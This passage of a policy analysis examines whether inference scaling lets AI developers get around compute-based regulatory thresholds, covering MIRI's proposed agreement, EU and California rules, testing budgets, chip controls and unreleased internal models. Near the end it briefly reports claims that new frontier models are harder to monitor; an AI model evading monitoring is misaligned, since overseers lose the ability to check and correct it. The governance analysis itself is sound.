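MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The agreement would rest on three thresholds, all far lower than those in current law:

- Developers would have to declare training runs above 10^22 operations, get approval for them and accept oversight.
- No one could do more than 10^23 operations of post-training on a model.
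- No one could carry out a training run above 10^24 operations.

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla examined whether inference scaling would let developers get around these limits. He did the work on a MIRI fellowship, but it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's view. He concludes that a developer using a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference to compensate. His token counts for GPQA Diamond, given earlier, imply about 14 times more.

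Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of 25 times is almost exactly Ord's rule of thumb, but the two disagree about how far this exchange rate extends. Ord's example depends on the rate holding over a 10,000-fold increase in inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance eventually levels off, which weakens the worry that a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27.

He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On another test, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, which suggests that a low training threshold would limit the most difficult work even if users had plenty of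 inference compute. This supports using thresholds, but the evidence comes from one pair of models.

The analysis covers how many tokens a model uses in a benchmark run, but not the effect of making many attempts and keeping the best. The danger may be greatest with that method, which can keep producing gains for much longer if a computer can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla names it as a subject for further study.

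He thinks training thresholds remain useful, but that whoever sets them should allow for the gains from inference and keep measuring how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. For MIRI's agreement, the allowance could be large. A model trained with just under 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^25 if its users ran 14 to 25 times more inference compute. To hold capability at that inference level to what a model trained with 10^24 operations normally offers, the limit would have to be about 10^23.

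MIRI's proposed limit on post-training may help more, because models learn to use a long chain of thought through RL. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 operations for Grok 4's post-training, a thousand times the limit. But the limit would do little about repeated attempts, which don't depend on longer reasoning.

### Lower thresholds, company rules and capability tests

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest change to current laws. Under Ord's formula, the EU would have to divide its threshold by about 25, to 4 × 10^23 operations, to account for a hundredfold increase in inference. But the European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and says that much compute is typical for a model with only a billion weights. A threshold four times higher would cover many models that pose little danger.

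In Europe, the pressure to change the threshold comes mostly from concern that it already covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. An internal Commission note from February had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The July text still sets it at 10^25. Raising it would exclude more harmless models, but also more models that become dangerous with heavy inference.

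Ord suggests a rule that covers any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model above 10^24 that has been post-trained to use heavy inference. He thinks this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. The lower threshold would also now apply to almost all leading models, because they have had that kind of post-training.

Adding customers' inference to the total would create a different problem, because a developer can't know on release day whether a customer will spend a dollar or a million dollars on a task. In the Forethought paper, Ord points out that current thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a total that included inference would depend on how someone used the object.

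Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. If a law applies to everything a large AI developer does, it doesn't matter whether the company's latest gains came from pre-training, RL or inference. The law can also cover unreleased models. But if it identifies large developers by revenue, it misses a well-funded company that hasn't started selling anything, and a small group running a stolen or open-weight model. California's lawmakers recognised part of this problem in SB 53's findings, quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), where they warn that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

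Regulators could also test what models can do. The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on benchmarks or a Commission decision, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Ord notes that California couldn't do this under SB 53. Capability tests address inference scaling most directly, but they come later than a compute estimate, cost more, and require someone to decide how much inference to use.

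### A safety test covers only the budget it used

If a model fails a dangerous task on a $100 budget, we don't know whether it would succeed with $10,000. This is a practical concern because, in the earlier cybersecurity results, models given twenty times as many tokens could complete tasks about seven times as long.

Repeated attempts cause the same problem even if each one has a fixed budget. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of completing a dangerous task. A tester who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who runs it 1,000 times will probably succeed at least once, so a clean test result is weak evidence of what that person could do.

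A safe result can also become outdated without any change to the model. At the rate chips are getting cheaper, the same money buys about twice as much inference after two years. Better software for running the model and new ways of organising agents would add to that. A developer that serves its own model could cap each customer's spending near the level it tested, although customers could open several accounts. Nobody can enforce a cap on a model whose weights are public.

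The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. According to Ord's paper for GovAI, the Code includes an instruction for developers to account for inference compute in their assessments. Ord argues that testing only the answers a model gives without reasoning isn't enough if people could run it with far more inference.

A sensible testing budget would depend on the threat. For a task that a small criminal group might attempt, a tester could start with what such a group could afford and add a margin for falling costs. That might come to $1 million for one task, too much to spend on every task in a large benchmark. Testers would have to save the largest budgets for a few of the most dangerous tasks and estimate results on the rest from how scores rise at smaller budgets. Those estimates could be too high if scores level off at larger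 budgets, or too low if a model that has failed 100 times would succeed with more compute.

### Whether control over chips becomes more powerful

Ord doubts that governments could use the supply of chips to control dangerous abilities that depend on heavy inference. A large training run works best with its chips close together in one data centre, which makes it easier for a government to find. A company that needs a new power plant also needs planning approval, which gives the government some influence. Inference can run in many smaller data centres, so Ord expects chip export controls, monitoring of data centres and "know-your-customer" rules, which make cloud companies check who is renting their chips, to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

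He is probably right about people who need only a few answers. If the earlier model with 100 billion active weights normally answers in 1,000 tokens, giving one question 10,000 times as much inference takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. An H100 running at 5% of its top speed, a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, would take about 11 hours. No export control or cloud rule is likely to stop someone from using one chip overnight.

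A million such questions would need about 5,200 chips for 90 days, twice as many as the 10^25 training run. Chip controls could make a difference at that scale. A state with stolen weights and too few chips could still use the model on its most important targets, but couldn't give thousands of analysts or hackers their own copies. The chip shortage would limit the state for as long as it used the model, whereas a country that finishes one training run keeps the weights permanently.

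The chips would also be easier to control where companies make them than where people use them. A handful of companies design most AI chips, and the supply of fast memory limits how many they can make, while data centres may be scattered around the world. Export controls therefore look better suited to limiting how much inference a country can do than to restricting who can run a particular model.

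Cloud companies are in a weaker position than chipmakers. Heavy misuse would be expensive, and they could notice a customer who suddenly rents thousands of chips. But a hacker's agents may use chips much as an ordinary software company's do, and the hacker could split the work among several providers. An AI developer can see more than a cloud company when people use its model through its own service, because it can see what they ask. Rules for cloud companies would matter most for open-weight and stolen models, which no developer is monitoring.

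A government could require cloud companies to report inference above a set amount per customer, just as laws now cover training above a set number of operations. This would catch large campaigns but would also produce many reports about legitimate businesses. Someone would have to investigate each report, and the cloud company may not be allowed to read its customers' data.

### Models that stay inside the company

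Inference used inside training creates a different problem for regulators. A company could secretly improve its best model through many rounds of amplification and distillation. The compute used would count towards the EU's training total, but in the GovAI paper Ord points out that the AI Act requires oversight only when the developer puts the model on the EU market. Until then, governments might not know that progress had sped up, and the public could not try the model and form opinions about it. Its eventual release could therefore be a much greater shock.

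The EU's rules give some earlier warning. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the compute threshold, so the notice can come before training ends. But the notice covers the amount of compute and how the developer estimated it, not what the model can do. A company that plans to use a model only for its own research may not have to notify the Commission.

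A company can also get more from a model than its customers do, by using more compute for inference. If it uses several thousand times as much per task, even a public model may have abilities inside the company that outsiders haven't seen. A threshold on training compute wouldn't capture this, because the weights are the same.

Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their best systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with that access could test unreleased models at the budgets the company actually uses and look for signs of a training loop that public data can't reveal.

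METR's investigation of Anthropic gives some idea of what they might find, though the company redacted much of the most informative evidence before publication. Companies can also withdraw a voluntary commitment, and other developers may not have made one.

Regulators also struggle to get independent information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. That month, several civil society groups urged the EU in an open letter to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about compute use and test results, because the EU's most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves.
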